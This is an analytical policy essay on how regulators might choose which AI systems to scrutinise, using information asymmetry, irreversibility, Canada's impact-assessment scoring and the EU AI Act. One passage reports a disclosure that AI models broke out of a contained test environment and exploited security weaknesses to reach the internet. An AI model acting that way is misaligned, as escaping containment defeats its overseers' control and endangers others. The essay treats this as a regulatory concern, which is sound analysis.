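People can challenge an AI system's result only if they can find out that someone used AI. The simplest way to measure how many know would be to ask them. If an employer's software scored 1,000 applicants and only 100 of them knew, 90% could not have challenged the score. The scarcity of notices to candidates in New York City hints that applicants there may not be told, but nobody knows how many employers there used such software.

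Disclosure is the natural remedy and costs little. It lets an applicant ask for an explanation or correct a wrong date. But an applicant who knows about the screener still cannot tell whether it is fair, because that would require comparing thousands of decisions. Someone with access to the records has to make that comparison for applicants. Article 7 of the AI Act already includes the imbalance between deployers and affected people as one of its factors, but only for changing the list of uses.

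Employers lack information too, because applicants know their own abilities better. Akerlof argued that an employer who could not judge individuals might use race as an easy indicator of schooling and skill, even without prejudice. A talented applicant from the rejected group would then gain little from extra training, because one person's training would barely change the employer's view of the group. A CV screener that marks down career breaks could have the same effect on parents. Telling applicants that the employer uses a screener would not correct this, but an audit might.

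### A spam filter, a CV screener and an unreleased model

A rule that ranked systems only by information asymmetry would waste scrutiny on email spam filters. The provider keeps the filter's methods secret from the office that uses it, and someone whose message goes missing may never find out why. But the usual harm is a lost email, which the recipient can often find in the junk folder. Publishing the methods would also make the filter less effective, because spammers would adapt to them.

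The CV screener has all the same information gaps, and a mistake can keep someone from getting a job. Information asymmetry is therefore a reason to examine the screener, but it adds little because the EU's list of uses already includes it. It helps more in deciding what to require, which would be error rates for the employer, notices for applicants and an audit of the results.

A powerful model that its developer uses only internally, to write code and run experiments, is a harder case. The developer is both provider and deployer, so there is no uninformed customer. Writing code is not on the EU's list of high-risk uses. But the regulator and the people the model could harm may not know it exists. Brundage and colleagues want audits to cover internal use because a model can do damage without ever reaching a customer. *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model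 releases* (Nolan and Forlini, 2026) reports OpenAI's July 2026 disclosure that its models had broken out of a contained test environment and exploited security weaknesses to reach the internet.

Information asymmetry is therefore a good reason to examine the internal model, but only after something has made its developer report it, because officials cannot rank a model they have never heard of.

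Some of what a regulator doesn't know is also unknown to the developer. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* treats gaps in scientific understanding separately from information asymmetries, because developers cannot always predict how their own models will turn out. If the developer and the regulator are equally ignorant of what the internal model might do, there is no asymmetry between them, although the danger may be at its greatest. An audit of the company's files would not reveal what the model might do, so someone would have to run new tests.

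These cases support the objection that a gap in knowledge does not measure harm. The best reply is to require officials to have some other reason to think that a system could do serious harm, and then let them use the gaps to decide whether to require a notice, an audit, new data or approval.

### When companies prefer not to know

A company may also decide not to find out about a risk. The firm in the earlier example has 20 million in assets, and its accident would do 100 million of harm. Suppose there is a 10% chance that its product has a fault that will cause the accident. A test costing 1 million would reveal the fault, which would cost 30 million to repair.

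If the firm tests and repairs, it expects to spend 1 million plus 10% of 30 million, or 4 million in total. If it does neither, it expects to pay only 10% of 2 million, or 200,000. Society would gain from the test, because spending 4 million would prevent an expected 10 million of harm. The firm would lose by it. (With assets of only 20 million, it might not even be able to afford the repair.)

A duty to disclose known faults gives a firm even less reason to run the test, because it has to disclose only the faults it finds. A rule that measured only asymmetry would have the same flaw, since a firm that found no faults would know no more than the regulator and so would appear to pose no problem. American chemical companies faced similar incentives under the 1976 law.

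The remedy is to count missing evidence against the provider, as the EU does with "no data, no market". A vendor that had never measured how its screener treats foreign qualifications would have to do so before selling it. The regulator would need to specify the tests, because vendors would otherwise choose the ones they expected to pass. Small firms might also struggle to pay for the testing. Some providers will honestly not have the information. Wan and colleagues give a developer credit if it says so and names the company that does, for example when only a cloud provider knows how much energy a model used. That is fair in a transparency index, but in a safety law it could reward a company for not trying to get the information.

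Direct evidence that AI companies deliberately avoid learning about their systems is hard to find, partly because a test that a company decides not to run produces no results that could leak. The closest case involves OpenAI, but it is mainly about paperwork.

### Documents that inform nobody

In May 2026 OpenAI published the safety framework that California's law requires, which said the company would place each new model in one of three risk tiers for each of four dangers, including loss of control. Nolan and Forlini report that the Midas Project, a non-profit watchdog, alleges that OpenAI then released three models without publishing any tiers. OpenAI says it is confident that it complied. It assessed the models under its own older framework and rated one of them "critical" for its ability to carry out cyberattacks, but according to the Midas Project, that framework does not assess loss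 of control.

OpenAI ran and published many tests, so the episode does not show that it avoided finding anything out. But if the allegation is right, the public had a document explaining how the company would grade the risk of losing control of a model, but no grades. A regulator that checked only whether the framework existed would not have noticed that the grades were missing.

Audits can fail in the same way. Brundage and colleagues warn that audits could become a "checkbox exercise", and that companies can influence the timing, scope and publication of outside assessments. Companies might also shop around for a lenient auditor. Even a good audit can become misleading within days if the developer changes the model, so Brundage and colleagues recommend that an audit's conclusions lapse when the facts behind them change.

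Better drafting solves part of the problem. Earlier editions of the transparency index gave a developer credit for stating that its language model could generate text. Wan and colleagues now ask which abilities the developer specifically trained it to have, and they count a test as reproducible only if the developer has published the code and prompts. A regulator could likewise reject a statement from the CV screener's vendor such as "We tested for bias and found no significant problems", and require selection rates for each group with enough detail for an independent tester to repeat the work. The regulator could then have a few of the tests repeated each year and compare the results with the vendors' figures.

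## Can irreversibility decide which systems to examine?

A regulator that repeats a vendor's tests may find a fault only after customers have started using the product. Finding it late does little harm if the vendor can withdraw the product and repair the damage, but otherwise someone needed to examine the product before its release. EU chemicals law already applies this reasoning to substances that persist for years, and economists have worked out the value of keeping a decision open.

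### The value of waiting

In *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974), Arrow and Fisher considered a piece of wilderness that someone wants to develop. Nobody can restore it once it is cleared, but people who wait can still develop it later, and in the meantime they may learn how much the wilderness is worth. A decision-maker who expects to learn should therefore be more reluctant to develop than one who ignores that possibility. The economist Claude Henry published a similar result the same year. Economists call the extra value of waiting an option value, or more precisely a quasi-option value.

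Suppose an AI system brings benefits worth 10 in each of two years. Before the second year, researchers find out whether it is harmful, and there is a 20% chance that it is. A harmful system that stays in use causes a loss of 100 in the second year. If the developer withdraws it, that year's result is zero.

| Choice | First year | Second year, on average | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release now, with the ability to withdraw | 10 | 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 0 = 8 | 18 |
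| Release now, with no ability to withdraw | 10 | 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 100 = −12 | −2 |
| Wait, then release only if harmless | 0 | 0.8 × 10 = 8 | 8 |

Releasing the system now has a value of 18 if the developer can withdraw it and −2 if the developer can't. Waiting has a value of 8 in both cases, so releasing now is better only if the developer can withdraw the system. The chance that the system is harmful and the damage it would do in use are the same in both cases, so a regulator who looked only at those two figures would treat the systems alike.

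Now suppose the chance of harm is 15%. A release that nobody can withdraw is worth 10 + 8.5 − 15 = 3.5. An ordinary cost-benefit analysis would approve it because 3.5 is more than zero, but waiting is worth 8.5. In this example, the analysis makes that mistake whenever the chance of harm is between 10% and about 18%. Below 10%, releasing immediately is better than waiting, even if the release is permanent.

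*On option values in environmental and resource economics* (Traeger, 2014) distinguishes two measures of the benefit of waiting. The quasi-option value is what learning is worth to someone who has already waited. Here it is the full 8.5, because someone who waited and learned nothing would do best never to release the system. The net gain from waiting subtracts the 3.5 that an immediate release would have brought, which leaves 5. Officials deciding whether to delay a release need the net gain.

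Waiting is worthwhile only if someone learns something in the meantime. The OECD makes this a separate condition, alongside uncertainty and irreversibility. This condition is hard to meet for AI, because much of the evidence about a system comes from people using it. If researchers could discover a harm only by watching real customers use the system, they would learn nothing about that harm by delaying its release for a year.

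A developer that wants to publish a model's weights can sometimes avoid this problem by first running the model on its own computers, where it can switch the model off. Suppose this brings only 7 in the first year, because some customers need their own copy. The developer then publishes the weights only if the model proves harmless, so the plan is worth 7 + 8, or 15. That is nearly twice the value of waiting and much better than publishing at once.

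### People, published models and agents

"Irreversible" can describe a harm to a person, the release of a model, or an action an agent takes. These depend on different things and call for different precautions.

| What nobody can undo | Example | What it mostly depends on | Possible precaution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm to a person | A death after bad medical advice | Who uses the system, and for what | Examine that use beforehand |
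| A release | Publishing a model's weights | How the developer distributes the model | Host the model first |
| An agent's action | Sending a payment; deleting files | What the agent has permission to do | Backups, delays, requests for confirmation |

Australia's government could refund the money it wrongly claimed under Robodebt, but it could not bring back the people who had killed themselves. Lesser harms can be permanent too. An employer can apologise to an applicant its CV screener wrongly rejected, but by then someone else has the job.

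Because harm to a person depends so much on the use, a rule based on that harm soon resembles a list of uses. *HALF* (Mekky, El Herraoui and colleagues, 2025) tests language models for bias and gives more weight to areas where biased answers do more damage. Medicine, law, recruitment and mental health get triple weight because Mekky and colleagues thought the harm there could be irreversible. General chatbots get the lowest weight, partly on the grounds that their users typically have other sources of information and understand the system's limits. A lonely teenager who confides in a chatbot may have neither advantage. Mekky and colleagues acknowledge that their weights involve subjective judgement, and that medical translation, for example, should get more weight than other translation.

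Publishing a model's weights is irreversible, whatever people use the model for. Anthropic was able to shut down two of its models in June 2026 because they ran on computers it controlled. If people had downloaded copies of the weights, no order could have recalled them. Even a limited release can become permanent. In 2023 Meta shared the weights of its LLaMA model with approved researchers, and within about a week someone had posted them online for anyone to download.

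Officials usually don't need a laboratory to check whether a developer has published a model's weights, so publication is much easier to use as a trigger for scrutiny than a capability test. A developer also can't avoid this trigger by changing its marketing. But publication alone does not make a model dangerous. Once published, a small model that only writes limericks is as impossible to recall as one that designs computer viruses, so officials would also need some evidence of what a model can do.

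Publication also reduces information asymmetry, because outsiders can examine the model themselves. The AI Act exempts developers of openly published models from some documentation duties, unless the models pose systemic risk. Lawmakers who relied on both irreversibility and information asymmetry would therefore have one reason to treat a published model more strictly and another to treat it more leniently.

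Whether an agent's action can be reversed depends largely on the systems the agent is connected to. A bank may be able to reverse a card payment but not a transfer to a fraudster who has emptied the account. Deleting a folder does little damage if the office made a backup the night before. An agent built on a weak model can delete the only copy of a company's customer records, and neither a compute threshold nor a test for dangerous capabilities would detect this risk.

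Irreversibility is a good way to choose which actions a person should check. Suppose an agent takes 1,000 actions a day, including 10 that can't be undone. A user can confirm those 10 in a few minutes, but if they had to confirm all 1,000, they would soon approve them without reading. The provider can often make such actions reversible, for example by holding large payments for a day.

Irreversibility, like information asymmetry, is a poor way to rank whole systems unless officials also consider how serious the harm is. For systems that could do serious harm, it helps officials decide when to examine them. They need to examine a permanent release beforehand, but they can let a hosted service start and correct it later, as long as its early mistakes are not permanent.

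### Canada's impact levels

Canada's federal government has graded its own automated systems partly by reversibility since 2019. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* covers systems that make administrative decisions about people or help officials to make them. Before using such a system, a department must fill in a questionnaire, which puts the system in one of four levels, and publish the result. The 2023 version of the directive set these requirements, among others:

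| Level | Typical effects of a decision | Outside experts to consult | Who makes the final decision | Special approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | Reversible and brief | None | The system may | None |
| II | Likely reversible and short-term | At least one | The system may | None |
| III | Difficult to reverse and ongoing | At least one | A person | The department's most senior official |
| IV | Irreversible and perpetual | At least two | A person | The Treasury Board, a committee of ministers |

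A department could also meet the requirement for expert review by publishing the system's specifications in a peer-reviewed journal.

The directive's definition includes software that only follows written rules, so it would probably cover a scheme like Robodebt, which the AI Act probably would not. But according to the Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, the directive does not apply to the tax agency or the armed forces. It also leaves out systems from before April 2020 unless a department has significantly modified them. The directive does not regulate private companies, so it does not cover a bank's credit model or a shop's CV screener.

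### One question among 65

In practice, a system's level depends on a total score to which reversibility contributes very little, although the table suggests that the level depends on how reversible the system's effects are. The May 2026 version of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* has 65 questions about risk, worth up to 169 points in total.

| Subject of the questions | Maximum points |
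|---|---|
| Data | 55 |
| Impact | 52 |
| Project | 22 |
| System | 17 |
| Algorithm | 15 |
| Decision | 8 |

A system is in Level I if it scores up to 25% of the points, Level II up to 50%, Level III up to 75% and Level IV above that. One of the 20 impact questions is about reversibility and another is about how long the effects last. Both have four possible answers.

Suppose the four answers to each question carry one to four points. A department gives its system 36 points, including one because the effects are reversible and one because they are brief. Changing those answers to "irreversible" and "perpetual" would raise the score to 42, or 24.9%. The system would still be in Level I, although its effects would match the description of Level IV.

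In an earlier edition of its *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* page, the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat wrote that reversibility and duration distinguished the levels. The current edition adds the system's context and the risk in its data, which better describes how the scoring works. The Government of Canada's *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024), a draft revision, also included context and data alongside reversibility in the definitions of the levels.

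A department can earn up to 77 points for precautions through another 41 questions. If it earns at least 80% of these points, it can take 15% off its risk score. A system with 95 risk points, or 56%, would be in Level III. After the deduction it would have about 81 points, or 48%, and drop to Level II, where the 2023 rules did not require a person to make the final decision. A good appeals process makes mistakes easier to undo, but departments also earn points for precautions that do not, such as consulting the communications office.

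### How a department scored its own system

Canada's unemployment insurance programme makes about 300,000 recalculations a year, when new information arrives about a person's claim. The department in charge developed a model to predict which recalculations would change nothing, so that it could close those cases and let officers work on the rest. Employment and Social Development Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results*, based on an older version of the questionnaire, gave the system 30 points and placed it in Level I. The directive then required no notice to claimants and no outside review.

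The department answered that the effects of a decision were reversible and brief, and each answer scored one point. Asked to explain, it wrote that the model would reduce the backlog and ease officers' workload. Those are reasons to use the model, but they have nothing to do with whether anyone can undo its mistakes. The department used the same paragraph to explain its answers on rights and equality.

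"Reversible" is still a defensible answer. Officers can recalculate a claim later, and the department said they would if a claimant enquired. It also planned random checks. In its answer on economic effects, it acknowledged the worst case, in which someone owed a higher benefit has their case closed as "no change".

A person whose case is wrongly closed may never find out. Suppose the model wrongly closes 1,000 cases in which people are owed money. Random checks find 50 of them and another 100 people enquire, so the department repairs 150. The other 850 people lose the money permanently, although the department could have reversed every one of those decisions. A score for reversibility should include the chance that somebody will notice the mistake, which depends on what the affected people know. By rating the system's effects as reversible, the department helped keep the system at a level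 where claimants did not have to be told about it.

Publishing such answers at least lets outsiders criticise them, but public records often leave out what a critic would need. In *Bureaucratic Silences*, Das, Tessono and colleagues (2026) analysed Canada's separate register of 409 government AI systems, including this one. They found that entries rarely describe how departments train staff to interpret a system's output, and that many do not mention uncertainty. They concluded that such registers risk offering "visibility without contestability".

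Immigration decisions show how much judgement is involved in choosing a level. Immigration, Refugees and Citizenship Canada's *CIMM* (2023), a reply to a parliamentary question, reports that the department had published seven assessments. The department put a system for spouses' applications and one for visitors' visas in Level II, where effects are usually short-term, but a refusal could separate a couple for years. Level II might still be reasonable if the systems only sort applications and officers make every refusal.

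The questionnaire also gives an advantage to departments that know less. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat tells departments to choose the lowest-scoring option when they do not know the answer to a question. A department that had never studied how long its mistakes last could therefore score lower than one that had found that they last for years. The EU's "no data, no market" rule for chemicals takes the opposite approach.

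Outside review is supposed to catch such errors, but a guide from the Government of Canada (2025) requires it only for Levels II to IV. A department that wrongly puts its system in Level I therefore doesn't need the review that might have found the mistake. The government could reduce the problem by having someone else rescore a random sample of Level I systems each year.

Officials have tried to improve the questionnaire, and the World Privacy Forum's *AI Governance on the Ground* reports that the team in charge calls it a work in progress. The Government of Canada's *Text changes to the Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* (2025) changes the question about duration from how long effects "will" last to how long they "could" last. Departments also have to describe the risks behind their answer. A new question covers what would happen to people whom the system wrongly included or overlooked,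 such as the underpaid claimant. The 2024 draft of the directive would have helped that claimant too, because it proposed public notice at every level.

### Can Article 7 separate any cases?

The EU AI Act leaves officials much less room for judgement. When the Commission considers adding a use to the high-risk list, Article 7(2)(i) requires it to weigh how easily someone could correct or reverse the system's results, given the available technical solutions. But the Commission must not treat a result that harms health, safety or fundamental rights as easily reversible. The text provides no way to rebut this rule, so it is stronger than an ordinary presumption.

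The Commission can add a use only if it poses a risk of exactly these harms, so on this reading factor (i) gives the same result for every serious candidate. A program that sometimes delays a student's grant by a week and one that sometimes sends an innocent person to prison both affect fundamental rights, and the Act treats neither harm as easy to reverse. The words about technical solutions then have almost no effect.

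The Act can also be read more generously. It refers to the "extent" to which a result is reversible and only rules out calling such harms "easily" reversible, so the Commission could still distinguish harms that are hard to undo from harms that are permanent. The late grant would then count as less serious than the prison sentence. The Commission could also reach that conclusion without factor (i), because factor (f) covers the intensity of the harm.

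The provision may have more effect when the Commission considers removing a use from the list, since the same factors apply. Even if a benefits agency corrected every wrong refusal within a day and paid compensation, the Commission could not call the harm easily reversible. It could take the agency's precautions into account under other factors, such as whether a person can override the system, but a provider gets no credit under the reversibility factor for making mistakes much easier to undo.

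Legislators had a sensible reason for writing it this way. Officials often defend a faulty system by pointing out that people can appeal, but many people don't, and those who do may lose their home before they win. The Canadian assessment shows how easily a department can tick "reversible". The EU's version prevents this, but it gives every candidate system the same answer. Canada's four answers can separate a week's delay from a permanent loss, although the system's owner chooses the answer and the choice barely affects the score.

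A better test would measure reversibility instead of presuming it. For a use that is already common, officials could measure how many wrong decisions were discovered, how long each correction took and how much of the loss the person recovered. For a new use, they would have to estimate these figures, and the provider would have a reason to be optimistic. Officials could start from the record of similar decisions made by people.

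### Is everything irreversible?

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein has objected that irreversibility is an ambiguous idea. In one sense every loss is permanent because time runs in only one direction, so even an afternoon that an applicant spent correcting a form is gone for good. In a narrower sense almost nothing is irreversible, because people can restore a great deal if they spend enough. A law that treated every irreversible harm as a reason to stop an activity would therefore either stop everything or depend on an unstated judgement about which losses matter.

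Defining irreversibility by the cost of undoing a harm answers part of this objection. Restoring a deleted file from a backup might cost $5 and rebuilding a lost customer database might cost $500,000, and a regulator can compare the two without deciding whether either loss is truly irreversible. But money is a poor measure of the harm of a death, and people disagree about what cost is acceptable, so the cutoff remains a political choice.

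Sunstein also pointed out that precautions cause permanent losses of their own. If a hospital waits a year for a program that detects sepsis earlier, patients it would have saved may die in the meantime. The OECD similarly notes that people who have paid for a fishing fleet cannot easily get their money back, because a fleet has few other uses. An AI company that builds a testing centre to satisfy a rule is in much the same position if legislators repeal the rule.

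An option value calculation can include these costs. In the example with a 20% chance of harm, waiting gives up the first year's benefit of 10 and avoids an expected loss of 20. If the first year's benefit were 25, because the system would save lives at once, a permanent release would be worth 25 + 8 − 20, or 13. Waiting would still be worth only 8, so releasing the system would be the better choice even though nobody could withdraw it. Sunstein thought that regulators should be willing to pay something, but not an unlimited amount, to keep their options open when a loss would be serious and hard to reverse.

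The calculation needs figures that officials rarely have, such as the chance that a new model will turn out to be dangerous. They may find it easier to ask what a delay would teach them. A six-month delay could be worthwhile if outside experts would use it to test whether the model can help novices make a biological weapon. If the developer would only repeat its earlier tests, its customers would lose six months of use and officials would learn nothing new.

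## Where do the two methods disagree, and can they be combined?

A regulator who relied only on capability, only on information asymmetry or only on irreversibility would often examine the wrong systems. It is fairer to compare the EU's use categories with a score that combines all three properties.

### Eight systems scored both ways

The ratings below are judgements about the finished product that a customer gets, not the model underneath it. Most of the EU classes follow the European Commission's draft guidelines. For the other two, Teichmann's *Risk, Reasonableness and Residual Harm under the EU AI Act* counts spam filters as minimal-risk, and Nannini and colleagues find that a coding agent normally has only transparency duties under the AI Act. Suppose Low counts as zero points, Medium as one and High as two, and the regulator closely examines every system with a total of at least four.

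| System | EU class | Capability | Information asymmetry | Irreversibility | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CV ranker | High-risk | Low: scores documents | High: applicants cannot check it | Medium: someone else gets the job | 3 |
| Exam-monitoring tool | High-risk | Low: flags odd behaviour | Medium: students know it is there, but not what it flags | Medium: an appeal can clear a student | 2 |
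| Spam filter | Minimal risk | Low: sorts messages | High: its methods are secret | Low: most lost emails turn up | 2 |
| Companion chatbot | Transparency duties | Medium: can influence a user over months | High: parents never see the provider's logs | High: a user may come to serious harm | 5 |
| General coding agent | Transparency duties, if its provider excludes high-risk uses | High: can write and run almost any program | Medium: customers can read its code | High: can delete the only copy of data | 5 |
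| Image generator | Transparency duties, plus the ban on sexual images | Medium: makes convincing fakes | Medium: viewers may not recognise a fake | High: nobody can recall a picture that has spread | 4 |
| Welfare-fraud score | High-risk | Low: ranks claims | High: claimants may not know they have a score | High: a family may lose its home | 4 |
| Power-grid controller | High-risk, if it directly protects a critical operator's grid | Medium: moves real equipment, but does little else | Medium: engineers can test it, the public cannot | High: a long blackout can kill | 4 |

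The methods agree about the spam filter, the welfare-fraud score and the grid controller, and disagree about the other five systems. The eight examples were hand-picked, so five out of eight isn't an estimate of how often the methods would disagree across the whole market.

### The CV ranker and the exam tool

The CV ranker falls one point short of the cutoff and the exam tool falls two short. Neither system can do much, and people can at least partly repair most of their mistakes. But the three properties being scored don't measure how many people a system judges or how badly those people need a good result. An exam tool that watches 200,000 students and wrongly flags 1% of them puts 2,000 students under suspicion. The European Commission justifies listing recruitment partly by arguing that it is the main way into the labour market and that employers have more power than applicants. Nor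 do the three properties measure these factors, so the use list is more convincing for both systems.

The list's boundaries around the exam tool are harder to defend. Under the draft guidelines, a program that watches students during a test is high-risk, but one that checks their essays for plagiarism afterwards is not, though a university may expel a student because of what either program finds. The draft also exempts a program that an invigilator consults only after noticing something suspicious. In the European Commission's example, the program compares the student's behaviour with known patterns of cheating and reports a match. This looks very much like profiling, which is supposed to rule out the exemption, and the report could turn a vague doubt into an accusation. A property scheme would rate all three programs about the same.

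### The companion, the coding agent and the image generator

A companion's risk class under the EU AI Act can depend on whether its user talks or types. The European Commission treats inferring emotions from someone's voice, face or typing rhythm as emotion recognition, which is high-risk where the Act doesn't ban it. One of its examples is a smartwatch that detects its wearer's mood and suggests ways to improve it. But inferring emotions from the content of typed text doesn't count. A companion designed to detect sadness in a teenager's voice would therefore be high-risk, while one that detected it in the teenager's typed messages would not. The teenager could become equally dependent on either, so the property scores are the better guide here.

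The coding agent's class also depends little on its dangers. Nannini and colleagues note that a draft EU cybersecurity standard flags open-ended code execution as a risk, but the standard supports duties that apply only to high-risk systems. Under paragraph 12 of the European Commission's draft, the agent could be high-risk because of a gap in the provider's sales material, but not because it can wipe a customer's database.

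Nannini and colleagues want providers to first list every external action an agent can take, the systems it connects to, and the people it affects. A regulator could base the irreversibility rating on this list. An agent that only suggests code to a programmer might then see its rating drop from High to Low, leaving it with three points, below the cutoff.

The image generator is a closer call. For sexual images, the EU already considers purpose, capability and safeguards together. For other fakes, it mostly relies on marking them, which may not help a restaurant if a fake photograph of rats in its kitchen spreads before anyone checks the mark. But the generator scores exactly four points, so a regulator who rated any of its properties one step lower would leave it alone.

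### Five combined designs

Since each method catches systems that the other misses, several governments and researchers have combined them or added a different trigger.

| Design | Who classifies | Who checks | What a wrong answer costs | How a firm might game it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A use list that evidence can rebut | The provider, starting from the list | An authority, usually after sale | A harmful system escapes its duties | Run only the tests it expects to pass |
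| Model tests plus use rules | The developer for the model, the provider or deployer for the use | A model regulator and a sector regulator | A system that neither rule covers goes unexamined | Keep the model just under the threshold and exclude listed uses on paper |
| Rules for the largest developers | The firm, from its own accounts | A regulator or an industry body | A dangerous small firm goes unexamined | Split its spending among subsidiaries |
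| A points scheme | Whoever fills in the questionnaire | Officials who rescore a sample | One bad answer moves a system across a cutoff | Improve the answers that are cheapest to change |
| An incident trigger | The regulator, after reports of harm | The regulator, using the reports | People suffer harm before anyone examines the system | Discourage reports, or rename the product |

### A use list that evidence can rebut

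Legislators could presume that any system on the use list is high-risk, but let its provider rebut this by showing that the system can do little, that the people affected can check it, and that its mistakes are easy to undo. The maths teacher with the homework tool might be able to show all this in an afternoon.

EU legislators have adopted a narrow version of the idea. Gasiola and colleagues write that under the AI Act, legislators and the Commission assess risk in the abstract, while providers and deployers do part of the concrete assessment. The exemption in Article 6(3) is part of the concrete assessment, but it mostly requires evidence about the system's task. According to the European Commission, the provider must state the system's purpose, why its use is on the list, which exemption applies and why the system does no profiling. The provider doesn't have to report an error rate or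 say how anyone would correct a mistake.

A fuller version would let providers present such evidence, but they would produce it themselves. Suppose compliance costs €216,000, the low end of the earlier estimate for a small company, and an authority checks one exemption in ten. Cheating is then cheaper unless getting caught costs the provider more than €2.16 million. The European Commission encourages customers to look up a system's exemption in the EU database before they buy, which would add some scrutiny at little public expense.

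The exemption also works in only one direction, because a provider can use evidence to take a listed system out of the high-risk class but an authority cannot use it to add an unlisted companion. The Act's rules for general-purpose models work in both directions. If authorities had the same power over products, they could have acted on companions without waiting for new legislation.

### Model tests plus use rules

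The second half of the AI Act's structure already combines the two methods. Nannini and colleagues explain that when an agent is built on another company's model, the model and the system are legally separate, and their providers have different duties. Specialists can examine the model while the vendor examines the product.

Supporters disagree about how to select the models. *Regulating the AI Frontier*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, argues that using training compute has the further advantage of automatically sparing smaller developers, because the most compute-intensive models cost tens or hundreds of millions of dollars to train. The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, prefers a definition based on the capabilities that the laws are meant to address. It wants the US Congress to have a federal centre develop a definition that changes with the technology,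 partly because the legal definitions of a frontier model may otherwise diverge further.

Ball and Ramakrishnan object that a trigger based directly on dangerous capabilities would discourage developers from looking for them. A developer that found none would stay outside the law. Compulsory tests would weaken the incentive not to look, but officials would have to impose them on developers the law did not yet cover.

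Rules based on use can also cover much more than legislators expect. Ball and Ramakrishnan's example is HB 1709, a bill that Texas legislators considered until March 2025. It would have required risk plans and impact assessments for AI that materially affected someone's access to services or work. A business that advertised a job on social media might have needed both, because the platform's algorithm decides who sees the advertisement. A narrow list of regulated uses avoids most of this problem, though the EU's list includes systems that target job advertisements.

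The main gap in this design is that it can miss products like the companion, which scored five points out of six. If a small firm builds a companion on a model below the compute threshold, neither half of the law requires anyone to examine it, because the product isn't on the list either. Closing the gap would take a property test for finished products as well as models.

### Rules for the largest developers

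Ball and Ramakrishnan would make the company the main trigger for regulation. Their example is a law covering any developer that spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. The law would impose duties on the whole firm, including how it guards research secrets, screens staff and uses models internally. They leave open how strict these duties should be, from regular disclosure to the kind of constant inspection that nuclear power plants face.

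Ball and Ramakrishnan think an AI developer is more like a bank than a drug manufacturer. Regulators can approve a drug as a product because, once it has left the factory, the manufacturer rarely does anything that makes it more dangerous. But a bank can quickly make a safe financial product risky by mismanaging itself, so regulators supervise the bank. Suppose an AI developer has a highly capable agent that has no secret information about biological weapons, and a much weaker model that does. Tests of either model might find little to worry about, but someone inside the company could use the two together.

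A company is also easier to define than a model. Under a compute threshold, officials have to decide whether to count the computation used to produce synthetic training data or spent on a training run that failed and restarted, and when an updated model becomes a new one. A law that covers the company can instead require it to report regularly on any major new capability in anything it is training, storing or selling.

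Measuring spending raises accounting problems too. A company that rents out data centres would have to decide how much of their cost to count as spending on its own AI research. A developer could also divide its research among several subsidiaries to keep each below $1 billion. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that courts and regulators already know how to treat companies under common control as one, and that so few firms work at the frontier that an evasion would be obvious. Their reply is persuasive for the half-dozen best-known developers, but less so for a new one with a complicated set of foreign investors.

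California and New York already combine a model threshold with a company-size threshold based on revenue. Research spending would be a better measure of size because it would also cover a new developer with no customers. But it would still be a proxy, with the same weakness as the size threshold that left Silicon Valley Bank under lighter rules. A firm that spent $900 million could fall below the threshold and still do great damage.

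Ball and Ramakrishnan concede that they have no very good answer to the larger problem, that dangerous capabilities may spread to many firms behind the frontier. They also leave aside narrow systems such as those that process insurance claims, so their proposal would not cover the welfare-fraud score or a small firm's companion and could only supplement a use list.

Someone would also have to check what the large firms do. ARI, an American advocacy group, argues that each of the three leading developers has retreated from or worked around its own safety commitments in the past two years, and that no existing law requires a developer's precautions to be adequate. If so, a law that covered the right firms but let them write their own rules would achieve little. Lawfare describes an alternative that the US executive branch has been considering, an industry body whose rules would legally bind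 every frontier developer. Developers could appeal to a supervising agency and then to a federal court. Such a body would have more expertise than most government offices, but the firms it regulates might come to control it.

### Points schemes

A points scheme scores the answers to questions about a system and classifies the system by its total, as Canada's government does with its own systems. The questions can cover both use and properties, and critics can see which answers led to the classification.

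Among the eight systems, changing a single rating can change which ones need close examination. If a regulator decided that losing a job opportunity was highly irreversible, the CV ranker would rise to four points and join the systems that need it. If the image generator's provider published a long technical manual and persuaded officials to rate information asymmetry as Low, the generator would drop to three points and leave that group, even though its pictures would spread just as far.

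The method of combining the ratings matters even more. Multiplying them instead of adding them would give the welfare-fraud score a total of zero, the same as the spam filter's, because it is rated Low for capability. The reason to multiply is that a system that is harmless in one respect may be harmless overall, but the Dutch benefits scandal showed how much damage a welfare-fraud score can do.

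A regulator could add an override that puts any system that could kill someone or make someone lose their home in the top class. This would work like the output floor for banks, where a crude rule limits the result of a detailed calculation. But officials can't tell whether a score could make someone lose their home without knowing what the score is used for, so the override would bring use categories back into the scheme.

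### Incident triggers

A regulator could instead let most systems start with light duties and examine a system closely only after a set number of serious incidents. This puts little burden on harmless products and doesn't require the regulator to predict new uses. The FDA did something similar with pelvic mesh, though eleven years passed between its first warning and its order to stop sales.

The AI Act has no real equivalent for products. Article 80 lets an authority correct a provider's classification, but if an AI companion had harmed several users, there would be nothing to correct, because companions aren't on the Act's list of high-risk uses.

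Reports are also likely to lag far behind the harm. If the trigger is ten reports and only one harmed person in 50 makes one, about 500 people will have been harmed before an official starts a review. A fixed number would also single out popular products, so the regulator would need to consider the rate of incidents as well as the total. Such a trigger comes too late for a published model or a mass-casualty attack, but it could catch harmful hosted products that legislators did not foresee.

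### Has anyone compared the schemes?

No published study appears to have classified the same systems with both a use list and a property scheme to compare rater agreement, cost or accuracy in predicting harm. The closest studies examine only the AI Act.

In *Self-Service or Not?*, Schnitzer, Hoeving and Zillner (2026) had 78 employees of a very large company classify AI systems with an online questionnaire. Each of the 11 people in the pilot brought a real system from their own work, and some misclassified it because they thought about how someone might misuse it instead of what it was for. In the main trial, 21 of 67 participants found particular questions difficult. Nine of them named the question about whether other EU product laws required an independent assessment. Reading the list of uses may therefore be fairly easy, as its defenders argue, while the Act's product safety route is much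 harder. The study measured difficulty and confidence, but not whether two people would classify the same system the same way.

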